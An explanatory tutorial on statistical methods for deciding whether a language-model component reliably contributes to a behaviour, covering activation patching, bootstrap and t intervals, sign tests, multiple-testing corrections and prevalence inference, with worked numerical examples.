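# Deciding whether a model component is reliably active: pooled scores, bootstrap intervals and agreement across trials

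## Components, attribution scores and the three statistics

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour and how those parts pass information to one another. Much of the work consists of scoring parts. A researcher interferes with one part of a language model and measures how much the output changes on each of several prompts. The scores vary from prompt to prompt in size, and sometimes in sign, so a part with a large average score may matter to the behaviour in general or only on the few prompts the researcher happened to pick. Three statistics help distinguish these cases: the average score over all trials, a bootstrap confidence interval for that average, and the fraction of trials in which the score has the same sign.

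### Components

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads move and combine information across tokens, and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each token. Both add their results to the residual stream, where later layers can use them. The numbers a component produces on a given input are its activation. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for influential heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model with 24 layers of 16 heads each, or 384 heads to score.

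Researchers also work with finer parts, such as learned features. To find these, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. Each pattern is a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts features, neurons, heads and the connections between them as "model components". Here, "component" likewise means any part of a model that researchers can score separately. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output into another's input. A circuit is a small set of components and edges that researchers propose as the part of the model that performs a task.

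### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes a key detail of the prompt and records the new output.
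3. In the patched run, the researcher uses the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run.

The component's score is the output of the patched run minus the output of the corrupted run.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses a clean prompt about John and Mary, who visit a store together. The prompt ends with "John gave the bag to", so the right next word is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right next word is "John". The output measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", before the model converts the scores into probabilities.

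Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run and −2.0 in the corrupted run. Patching in head A's clean activation raises the corrupted run's logit difference to −0.5, so head A scores +1.5, which means its clean activation pushed the output towards the right answer, "Mary". Patching head B instead lowers the difference to −2.6, so head B scores −0.6 and pushed the output away from "Mary". Zhang and Nanda divide such scores by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, here 5.0, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Head A then scores 0.30 and head B −0.12. Each score for one component on one prompt pair is one trial.

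Some versions of the score discard the sign. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same ratio but sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because its statistical guarantees need bounded scores. Head B would get a zero, and we couldn't count how often it had opposed the answer.

Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one and measure how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use a logical example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* to show that the two directions can disagree. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run changes nothing, since B is still wrong, while corrupting A alone in a clean run ruins the result. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone fixes the output, while corrupting A alone changes nothing. A score near zero may therefore be due to the direction of the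 patch.

The direction of subtraction also matters because it determines the sign of the score. Barez and colleagues subtract the patched output from the original output, which gives a helpful component a positive score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so the same component gets a negative score. Either convention works as long as every trial uses the same one.

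### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive when a researcher wants to score each head at each position in a long prompt. Attribution patching is a fast estimate of the same quantity. It treats the model as if its output changed in a straight line with each activation:

score ≈ Σ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

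The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes when one number in the activation changes slightly, and the sum is over all the numbers in the activation. Suppose head A's activation has only two numbers, (1.2, 0.5) in the clean run and (0.2, 0.9) in the corrupted run. The differences are 1.0 and −0.4. If the gradients are 1.8 and 0.5, multiplying each difference by its gradient and adding the results gives an estimate of 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, close to the 1.5 from patching.

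Two forward passes and one backward pass (which computes gradients) produce these numbers for all components at once. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Edge attribution patching computes the same product for the activation passed along an edge.

Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports results for that version and for one that takes the gradient on the clean run and reverses the difference. The reversal flips the expected sign, so a researcher has to align the signs before pooling the two sets of scores. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares attribution patching with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B and finds a correlation of 0.983 between the scores but only 0.60 between the two rankings of heads.

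### Three meanings of "active"

Researchers call a component active in at least three senses. It may fire, meaning its activation is above zero on the input. It may contribute, meaning removing or replacing it changes the output. Or it may contribute in the same direction in most trials.

A feature's firing is weak evidence that it contributes to the model's output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) had the model Gemma-2-2B spot trigger words in a list and answer with the label the prompt assigned to them. In one autoencoder, they found nine features that fired on at least 90% of the prompts. Removing all nine cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average across 20 random sets. Because they removed the original nine together, some of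 those features may have contributed little. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes a similar distinction between features that mainly respond to the input and features that mainly affect the output.

The direction of a component's contribution can vary between contexts too. Hoang and colleagues also removed single features in different contexts and recorded how the model's output scores shifted. Few features shifted the scores in a consistent direction.

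From here on, a component is active if it contributes to the measured behaviour, not merely if it fires. It is reliably active if it contributes in the same direction in most trials.

### The three statistics on ten scores

Suppose a researcher draws ten prompt pairs independently, so that the choice of one pair has no bearing on the choice of another, and patches one head on each. The normalised scores, again invented, are:

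| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The pooled score is the mean of the n scores:

s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n = 2.5 / 10 = 0.25

On average, patching this head closes a quarter of the gap between the corrupted and clean outputs. The researcher usually cares about more than these ten pairs. Méloux and colleagues define the target as the mean score over the whole population of prompts and corrupted counterparts, and the pooled score estimates that mean. Asiaee asks researchers to state both this population and the population of interventions, because changing either one changes the claim.

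How far off could 0.25 be? The bootstrap estimates this from the ten scores themselves. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the basic algorithm:

1. Draw n scores at random from the n observed scores, putting each one back before the next draw. Some scores will turn up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the mean of this resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, say 10,000.
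4. Sort the resulting means. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% percentile interval.

The interval is [q₀.₀₂₅, q₀.₉₇₅], where the endpoints are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled means. One resample might consist of trials 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, which leaves out trials 2 and 5 and has a mean of 0.32. Over many resamples, the middle 95% of the means runs from about 0.08 to 0.42.

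The procedure takes little compute because it reuses scores that the researcher already has. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a case with 16 prompt pairs and 1,000 resamples that needed no new runs of the model. The statistic measured how well a model's activations separate contrasting prompts. The intervals were wide, and in 26 of 42 combinations of model and concept they crossed the threshold for a pass, which a single number would not have shown.

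Sign consistency is the fraction of trials whose score has the same sign as the pooled score:

c = (number of trials with sign(sᵢ) = sign(s̄)) / n = 8 / 10 = 0.8

The pooled score measures the average effect size, the interval measures the uncertainty of that average, and sign consistency measures how often the effect has the same sign across trials. If trial 3 had scored 2.7 instead of 0.7, the pooled score would rise to 0.45 and the interval would widen, but sign consistency would still be 0.8.

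Barez and colleagues define a related measure, behavioural coverage, as the share of prompts on which the effect reaches some minimum size in either direction. With a minimum of 0.2, coverage here is 0.7. The seven trials counted include trial 8, where the head lowered the output.

### Confidence, null hypotheses and false positives

The 95% in a 95% interval is its confidence level, which describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If a researcher repeatedly drew new sets of trials and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true mean. With few trials, percentile intervals contain it less often than that because they are too narrow.

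The null hypothesis here is that the component's true mean score is zero. A common rule is to reject it, and declare the component active, when the interval excludes zero, as the interval from 0.08 to 0.42 does. The false positive rate is the chance of declaring a component active when it has no effect. With an accurate 95% interval, this rate is 5%. If none of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M had any effect, the rule would still classify about 19 of them as active.

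The natural null hypothesis for signs is that positive and negative scores are equally likely, as with a fair coin. Ten tosses land on the same side at least eight times about 11% of the time. So the head's sign consistency of 0.8 is weak evidence by itself, even though the interval for its mean excludes zero.

### What varies between trials

All three statistics depend on what the researcher varied between trials. This could be the prompt's names, wording or template, or the corrupted prompt paired with it. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show that the choice of corrupted prompt determines what patching can detect. Pairing it with a prompt about the Louvre picks out components that handle the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version of the sentence picks out components that handle the language. Scores from the two pairings measure different things,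 so their average is hard to interpret.

Sampling randomness enters when a model generates text by drawing tokens at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from the choice of questions:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data variance comes from which questions are used. Repeated runs on the same questions show only prediction variance. Wang imagines two models with no randomness, one that answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another that answers 52 correctly. The gap of two would appear in every rerun, but a new draw of 100 questions would typically change a model's total by about five, so the gap is not evidence that one model is better. An ordinary patching run has no sampling randomness, so the same prompts and patch give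 the same score every time.

The remaining source is the analysis settings, which are the output measure, the method of corruption and the point at which the researcher takes the gradient. Changing them can reverse the sign of a score. Zhang and Nanda patched heads in GPT-2 small on prompts like the one about John and Mary. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to a name's internal representation, one early head appeared to hurt performance, although earlier work had found that it helps. The negative effect did not appear when they swapped the name for another. They suspect that the noise pushed the model into states that never occur on ordinary text.

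Agreement between trials is evidence of stability only over the things that varied between them. In three of their four conditions, Li and colleagues used prompts with a fixed order of symbols, so all five runs had identical inputs, and the method selected the same heads every time. They note that this does not test stability over new prompts. When they compared two ways of selecting heads, they gave a bootstrap interval over prompts only for the random-order condition, where the prompts differed.

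## Five trials that all have the same sign

Suppose a researcher patches an attention head on five independent prompt pairs and gets normalised scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.13. The pooled score is 0.20 / 5 = 0.04. Because all five scores are positive, sign consistency is 1.0 and the 95% percentile interval excludes zero. The interval therefore adds no evidence that the head is active beyond what the signs already give.

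### Why the percentile interval excludes zero

The bootstrap draws five scores with replacement from five positive numbers, so every resampled mean is positive. There are only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ordered draws, few enough to list in full. Their means range from 0.01 to 0.13. The 95% percentile interval runs from 0.012 to 0.086, and a 99.9% interval would also exclude zero.

Whenever all the scores share a sign, the bootstrap interval excludes zero, whatever the confidence level or the sizes of the scores. A researcher who has reported that every score is positive therefore adds no information by reporting that the interval is above zero.

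With three trials, the 95% bootstrap interval only tests whether all three scores have the same sign. The chance that all three draws land on the smallest score is 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the smallest score is the 2.5th percentile, and by the same argument the largest is the 97.5th. The interval therefore runs from the smallest score to the largest and excludes zero only if the signs agree.

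With five trials, the interval can exclude zero even when the signs disagree. Suppose one of the two scores of 0.01 were −0.01 instead. Only 1.5% of the resampled means would then be zero or negative, so the interval would still lie above zero, with a lower end of 0.002. Yet if each trial's sign were decided by a fair coin, at least four of the five would match 37.5% of the time.

### The t interval and the sign test

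The usual alternative for a small sample is the t interval:

s̄ ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator, and t is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. For five scores and 95% confidence, t is 2.776, compared with 1.96 for a very large sample. The five scores have a standard deviation of 0.051, so the standard error s / √n is 0.0228. The interval is 0.04 ± 0.063, or about −0.02 to 0.10, which includes zero.

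The t interval is exact only for normally distributed scores, and these don't look normal, since one trial supplies 65% of the total. That large score raises the average, but it raises the standard deviation more, which makes the interval wide enough to include zero. If the fifth score were 0.03 instead of 0.13, the pooled score would halve to 0.02, but the t interval would run from 0.008 to 0.032 and exclude zero.

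The sign test ignores the sizes of the scores. Its p-value is the chance that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed signs. The first trial can have either sign, and each of the other four then has a one-in-two chance of matching it:

p = (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625

Five trials cannot give a smaller two-sided p-value, however large the scores are. A researcher who had predicted a positive effect before collecting the data could use a one-sided test, which gives 1/32, or 0.031. The one-sided test isn't valid if the researcher chose the direction after seeing the scores.

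If a head's noise is symmetric around zero, the chance that n trials all have the same sign is 2^(1−n). Without that symmetry, the chance can be much higher. For example, a head that scores 0.01 on 90% of prompts and −0.09 on the other 10% has a true mean of zero, but five random trials are all positive 59% of the time. The formula also assumes that trials are independent, so it doesn't apply to data such as 240 test items drawn from twelve pairs.

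### Why percentile intervals are too narrow

Hesterberg gives two causes for the narrowness. One is that resampling treats the observed scores as the whole population, so the variance is in effect divided by n instead of n − 1. The bootstrap standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √(n/(n−1)). For the five scores it is 0.0204, while the usual formula gives 0.0228.

The percentile interval also doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. Five scores can lie close together by chance, which makes the standard error too small. The t interval compensates with a larger multiplier, but for roughly symmetric data the percentile interval behaves as if the multiplier were still 1.96. At n = 5, the two problems together make the percentile interval about 63% as wide as the t interval.

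Hesterberg calculates that, for normal data with a true mean of zero, such an interval misses zero 7.7% of the time on each side at n = 5, which gives a false positive rate of about 15% instead of the intended 5%. The rate is still about 10% at n = 10 and 7% at n = 20.

More resampling does not help. Ignoring order, five different scores yield only 126 distinct resamples, and the tie between the two scores of 0.01 reduces that to 56. Increasing the number of draws from 10,000 to a million makes the estimated percentiles more precise, but adds no information about prompts the researcher did not test.

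Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness when each trial is either right or wrong. They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew, and checked how often each kind of interval contained it. Percentile intervals and normal-approximation intervals both contained the true accuracy less often than their stated confidence level. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal-approximation intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

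### What better bootstrap intervals can repair

Several refinements of the percentile interval exist, and each repairs something different.

Hesterberg recommends the expanded percentile interval for small samples. It corrects the width by using more extreme percentiles of the same resampled means. At n = 5 these are roughly the 0.1st and 99.9th, which gives the five scores an interval of 0.01 to 0.11. Coverage generally improves a great deal, though Hesterberg still calls coverage at n = 5 poor.

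The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval adjusts the percentiles for skewed data and for bias in the estimate, but does not correct for narrowness. Like the percentile interval, it takes its endpoints from the resampled means, so neither interval can reach zero when every score is positive.

The bootstrap-t interval can, because it works differently. For each resample the researcher computes a t statistic:

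t* = (resampled mean − original mean) / standard error of the resample

The percentiles of t* then replace the standard multipliers in the t interval. This allows for skewness and for an uncertain standard error, and in larger samples it is more accurate than the percentile or ordinary t interval. With five scores it is erratic. About 1% of the resamples consist of one value repeated five times, so their standard error is zero and t* is infinite. Others have a very small standard error and a very large t*. Over all 3,125 resamples, the 95% bootstrap-t interval runs from 0.001 to 0.36. It barely excludes zero, and its upper end is almost three times the largest score.

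None of these methods can account for a kind of prompt that is missing from the sample. If the head has a strong negative effect on one prompt in ten, five trials will include no such prompt more often than not. For very small samples, Hesterberg suggests that it may be better to assume something about the shape of the distribution than to bootstrap. The t interval, for example, assumes normality, which may be wrong but is explicit.

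### How large a majority the signs support

A researcher can also put an interval around sign consistency, the share of all prompts in the population on which the head's score is positive. The ordinary bootstrap is useless when every score in the sample is positive, because every score in each resample is positive too and the interval is 1 to 1. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the normal approximation's interval also shrinks to a single point when a model gets every question right.

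The exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this. Its lower end is the share at which a result at least this good would have a probability of 2.5%. For n unanimous trials, the lower end p solves pⁿ = 0.025, so:

p = 0.025^(1/n)

For five trials this is 0.48, so five positive scores out of five are compatible with a head that raises the output on slightly less than half of all prompts.

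Bowyer and colleagues prefer two other intervals, because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. These are the Wilson interval, an improved normal approximation, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every true share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The lower ends for unanimous signs are:

| Trials, all with the same sign | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
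| 5 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

When all five trials have the same sign, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals exclude one half, but the exact interval does not. The simulations behind the recommendation to use the Wilson or Bayesian interval averaged over true accuracies from 0 to 1, which suits a benchmark. A test for an inactive head concerns only a true value of one half. At that value, all five signs agree 6.25% of the time, and both recommended intervals then give a false positive. The exact interval keeps the false positive rate below 5%, so it is safer for this test. When ten trials all agree, all three intervals comfortably exclude one half.

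### Testing 144 heads at once

Researchers rarely test one head. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads. Suppose that none of them affects the behaviour and that their scores are pure noise, normally distributed around zero. The expected numbers of false positives are:

| Trials per head | Chance that all signs agree | Heads with unanimous signs | Chance that the 95% percentile interval excludes zero | Heads that pass the interval |
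|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 36 | 25% | 36 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 9 | about 15% | about 22 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.3 | about 10% | about 14 |

These averages hold even if the heads' scores are correlated, as they usually are when every head is tested on the same prompts. But correlation makes the actual number less predictable, because one odd prompt can shift many heads' scores in the same direction.

Unlike the percentile rule, the unanimity rule quickly gets stricter as the number of trials grows, so it also rejects real effects. A head that raises the output on 90% of prompts has only a 35% chance of scoring positive in all of ten trials.

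The Bonferroni correction is a standard way to limit false positives across many tests. It divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 144 heads, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 144 = 0.00035, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. If all trials have the same sign, twelve give a p-value of 0.00049, which is too high, and thirteen give 0.00024, so a head needs at least 13 trials to pass.

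Holm's procedure gives the same protection as Bonferroni and lets the researcher declare at least as many heads active, sometimes more. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 144, the next with 0.05 / 143 and so on, and stops at the first failure. But the smallest p-value still has to pass the Bonferroni threshold, so with 12 trials or fewer the researcher cannot use the sign test to declare any head active under Holm either.

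The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the heads declared active. The researcher sorts the p-values, finds the largest rank k at which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 144, and declares the first k heads active. With ten trials, a unanimous head has a p-value of 0.00195, so unanimous heads are declared active if there are at least six of them. Chance alone would produce about 0.3 unanimous heads, which is about 5% of six. With five trials, a unanimous head has a p-value of 0.0625, which exceeds even the largest threshold of 0.05, so no head can be declared active. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways, but researchers can't assume either for heads in the same network.

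A researcher can also reduce the number of tests by using one set of prompts to choose candidates and testing only those candidates on new prompts. If the first set narrows 144 heads to 12, the Bonferroni threshold for the second is 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042, and nine unanimous trials are enough. Trials from the first set cannot count towards the nine, because the researcher used them to choose the candidates.

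### A fixed margin on ten queries

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used a pass rule with no significance test. They studied how system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a user's message, change the activations in 17 language models. For each model they picked the five layers whose activations changed most when they added a system prompt and the five that changed least. They replaced each group's activations with those from a run without a system prompt and measured the change in the model's answers to ten Python programming queries. The outcome, δ, was the change in the fraction of output lines that look like code. A model passed if:

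|δ, most affected layers| > |δ, least affected layers| + 0.01

Sixteen of the 17 models passed. In the three largest, δ was above 0.42 for the most affected layers and below 0.03 for the least affected.

The margin is fixed at 0.01, however much the results vary between queries. If both groups of layers had the same true effect and the noise were much larger than 0.01, a model would pass almost half the time. A single pass is therefore weak evidence unless the gap is large compared with the variation across queries. Usama and Chang plot that variation as one-standard-deviation bars for the 14 smaller models, but report no interval or test for the pass itself.

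The 17 results together are much stronger evidence. If each model had a one-in-two chance of passing, at least 16 would pass about once in 7,000 attempts. That figure assumes the models are independent, but they all answered the same ten queries, and six of them are different sizes of Qwen 2.5. The study gives good grounds to think that the pattern is common, but rather weaker grounds to think that it holds for any one of the smaller models.

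The same data would support a better test. For each query, a researcher could subtract the size of the change in the least affected layers from that in the most affected ones. Ten positive differences would give a sign-test p-value of 0.002, low enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 17 models. Nine out of ten would give 0.021, which is too high.

The least affected layers have nearly the same activations with and without the system prompt, so replacing those activations is almost bound to be a small intervention. More queries would not fix this problem with the comparison between the layers. A fairer control would change the activations in both groups of layers by the same amount.

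### Why the largest scores shrink on new data

A measured score is a true effect plus noise. Picking the highest of many scores favours heads with large true effects and also heads whose noise happened to be positive. The selected head's score is therefore too high on average, even if each head's score is unbiased on its own.

The bias can be as large as a typical effect. Suppose all 144 heads have a true mean of zero, and their pooled scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest pooled score will then be about 0.05 on average, which is more than the 0.04 in the example of five trials. If the researcher resamples only the highest-scoring head's scores, the bootstrap interval will not reveal this bias, because it will be centred on the inflated value. A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse for the weak effects that pass, because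 their scores need a larger upward error to pass it.

The remedy is to choose heads on one set of trials and estimate their effects on another. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) did this in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, using mathematical solutions in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but otherwise does the arithmetic correctly. They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured that sign's lead, its logit minus the logit of the opposite sign. They set their predictions and pass criteria before scoring the held-out data.

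Qwen-2.5-72B made 59 errors in the discovery set and 147 in the held-out set on the determinants of 4×4 matrices. In the discovery set, the head whose output most strongly favoured the written sign directly was head 44 in layer 77, which contributed 0.36 logits. On the held-out errors, the wrong sign led by 5.19 logits on average. Replacing the head's output with an average value reduced that lead by only 0.17 and reversed the sign in none of the 147 cases. Removing the part that distinguishes minus from plus in five MLP layers at once reduced the lead by 2.52, while doing the same to random sets of five layers reduced it by 0.42 on average.

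The 0.36 is a direct contribution and the 0.17 is the effect of removing the head, so the difference between them does not measure how much selection exaggerated the effect. The held-out test is still valuable because it showed, on far more than ten cases, that the top-ranked head was unimportant for these errors.

Agarwal and colleagues had a discovery set of just ten errors for Qwen on integration by parts, with 26 more held out. They tested 12 heads individually on the ten errors, and the strongest changed the lead by only −0.12. They did not repeat this test on the other 26, but they repeated the joint removal of MLP layers, which changed the lead by −0.76 on the ten errors and −0.98 on the 26. They treat the −0.98 as descriptive only, because its confidence interval is wide and the effect on the ten errors had not beaten random sets of layers.

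The Gemma-3-27B results can be compared directly because the same heads were removed in the same way on both sets. On integration by parts, removing one head in layer 60 changed the lead by −1.01 on 70 discovery errors and −0.45 on 73 held-out errors. Removing another head in that layer changed it by +1.36 on the discovery errors and +0.51 on the held-out errors. Both effects kept their sign but shrank by more than half.

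Selection may account for some of this, but probably not all. The ranking picked these heads by their direct contributions, which were close to zero for both, not by the size of their removal effects. The two sets were also separate batches of problems, not random halves of one batch, and differences between the batches are at least as plausible an explanation as selection. The joint effect of Gemma's MLP layers also shrank, from −2.86 to −0.91, while the corresponding effect in Llama-3.3-70B grew from −4.01 to −7.09.

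One head in Phi-4 had the largest direct contribution of any head in the study. Removing it changed the lead by −0.46 on 61 discovery errors in determinants, but when Agarwal and colleagues ran the discovery test again, the change was +0.01. Resampling the 61 scores from the first run could not have revealed this discrepancy, because the bootstrap measures how much the recorded scores vary between cases, not whether a second run would reproduce them.

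## Twenty trials in which the average and the majority disagree

Suppose a researcher patches one head on 20 independent prompt pairs and records the scores in logits. Four pairs score +2.0 and sixteen score −0.05. The pooled score is (8.0 − 0.8) / 20 = +0.36 and the 95% percentile interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.77, so the head looks reliably positive. But it lowered the output in 16 of the 20 trials, so its sign consistency is only 0.2, and the sign test gives p = 0.012 in the negative direction.

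### The arithmetic behind the two results

The resampled means differ only because some resamples contain more copies of the +2.0 scores than others. Each of the 20 draws has a one-in-five chance of picking one, so the number of copies, k, follows a binomial distribution. The resampled mean is:

(2.0k − 0.05(20 − k)) / 20 = 0.1025k − 0.05

| Copies of +2.0 (k) | Resampled mean | Chance of k or fewer copies |
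|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 63.0% |
| 7 | 0.67 | 96.8% |
| 8 | 0.77 | 99.0% |

A resample's mean is negative only when it contains none of the four large scores, which has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%. That is below the 2.5% in the lower tail of a 95% interval, so the interval narrowly excludes zero. A 98% interval would include zero. So would the 95% interval if one of the four large scores had been −0.05 instead, because 3.9% of resamples would then contain none of the other three. The t interval for the original scores, −0.03 to 0.75, also includes zero. Together, these results are moderate evidence at best that the mean is positive.

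The sign test compares the trials with 20 fair coin flips, which have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible outcomes. Of these, 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 6,196 have at least 16 tails. Doubling that proportion to allow for a majority in either direction gives 0.012.

### Mean effect and prevalence

Both calculations are correct. If 20% of all prompts score +2.0 and the other 80% score −0.05, the true mean is +0.36 and the head lowers the output on four prompts in five. The pooled score estimates the mean effect, while the count of signs estimates prevalence, the share of the population that shows a given kind of effect. Here the exact binomial interval for the share of prompts with a negative score is 56% to 94%.

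The right quantity depends on the claim. The mean is suitable for predicting the average change over thousands of prompts. But when a researcher writes that a head supports the correct answer on some task, readers usually take that to mean on most prompts, which is a claim about prevalence. Neither number alone shows that this head has a large effect in one direction on about a fifth of prompts and a very small effect in the other direction on the rest.

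*Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) simulated a similar contrast with two groups of 20 people. In the first group, everyone's true effect was close to 4. In the second, three-quarters of the people had effects near 0 and one-quarter had effects near 16, which also averages 4. A t-test found no significant difference between the group means (p = 0.78), but the estimated share of people with a detectable effect was 61 percentage points higher in the first group.

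### Prevalence inference in neuroimaging

Brain-imaging researchers have worked on this problem longer than interpretability researchers have. They typically record many trials from each person, then test whether the average effect across people differs from zero. Ince and colleagues propose testing each person separately and using the number of significant results to estimate how common the effect is.

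Some of those results will be false positives. If a proportion γ of the population would give a true positive, and each test has a false positive rate α, the chance that a randomly chosen person tests positive is:

θ = (1 − γ)α + γ

Solving for γ, when k of n people test positive, gives the estimate:

γ = (k/n − α) / (1 − α)

In one simulation, the population mean was zero and individual effects had a standard deviation of 2. Each of 50 people contributed 500 trials. The t-test across people found no evidence of a non-zero mean, but 32 of the 50 individual tests (0.64) were significant at the 5% level. The formula gives (0.64 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.62, with a 96% Bayesian interval of 0.47 to 0.76. Most of these people had real effects, but the effects went in both directions and cancelled out in the average.

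The method assumes that people are independent and that every test has the same false positive rate. It makes no assumption about how effects are distributed across people. It estimates the prevalence of detectable effects, so weak tests give a low estimate even when everyone has some effect.

*Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2015) identified a worse problem with averages. Many studies measure how accurately a classifier can tell two experimental conditions apart from a person's brain activity. Noise can push the estimated accuracy below chance, but the true accuracy cannot be below chance because a brain area cannot contain negative information. The true average is therefore above chance if even a few people have an effect, so a significant t-test supports only the conclusion that some people have one. In the paper's simulations, greater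 variation between people made a significant result more likely, the opposite of its effect on ordinary signed differences.

Signed patching scores avoid this problem, but absolute scores and scores that set negative values to zero, such as Asiaee's, do not.

Allefeld and colleagues call an effect typical if more than half the population has it. Their test uses the weakest result in the sample. Let p(m) be the chance that a person without the effect would score at least as high as the weakest of the N people tested. If at most a proportion γ₀ of the population has the effect, the chance that all N people score that high is at most:

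[(1 − γ₀) p(m) + γ₀]ᴺ

With five people, p(m) = 0.01 and γ₀ = 0.5, the bound is 0.505⁵ = 0.033, so the researcher can conclude that a majority has the effect. With four people the bound is 0.065, and even perfect measurements would only reduce it to 0.0625. As p(m) approaches zero, the bound approaches 0.5ᴺ, the one-sided p-value of a sign test in which all N signs agree.

They applied the method to brain scans of 12 people looking at pictures of objects from four categories. In about 27% of the brain locations analysed, they could conclude that at least some people's activity carried information about the category. In about half of those locations, the lower bound on prevalence reached 70%, the highest possible with their sample and settings. The method gives a lower bound rather than an estimate, and a single person without the effect can ruin the result.

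To use either method on a language model, a researcher has to choose a unit to replace the person. A prompt pair usually gives only one score, which is too few for a test within the pair. A prompt template works better because a researcher can fill it with many names or objects and test the head on each template separately. The prevalence is then the share of templates on which the head has a detectable effect. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* suggests a different use, in which the units are whole neural networks and the prevalence is the share of networks that show an effect.

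### Partial conjunction tests

A prevalence estimate generalises to units that the researcher did not test, so it needs a random sample from the population. Often a researcher has a handful of hand-written templates and wants to know only how many of those show the effect. Benjamini and Heller introduced a test for this in 2008. Its null hypothesis, as stated in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021), is that fewer than u of the n individual effects are real. Rejecting it shows that at least u of them are real, which means at least one when u = 1 and all of them when u = n. Rejection with u = n requires even the largest p-value to be below the threshold.

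For values in between, the researcher ignores the u − 1 smallest p-values and tests whether the rest still contain evidence of an effect. Using the Bonferroni correction for this step gives:

p(u) = (n − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value)

Suppose a researcher has predicted that a head raises the output, and one-sided tests on five templates give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.40. The results are:

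| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 templates | 5 × 0.001 | 0.005 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 4 × 0.004 | 0.016 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 3 × 0.012 | 0.036 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 2 × 0.03 | 0.06 |
| All 5 | 1 × 0.40 | 0.40 |

The researcher can claim an effect on at least three templates. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (Heller, 2012) shows that the largest u that passes is a valid lower confidence bound on the number of real effects, so the researcher can try several values of u without further correction. One extremely small p-value cannot produce this result by itself, because the test excludes it once u reaches 2.

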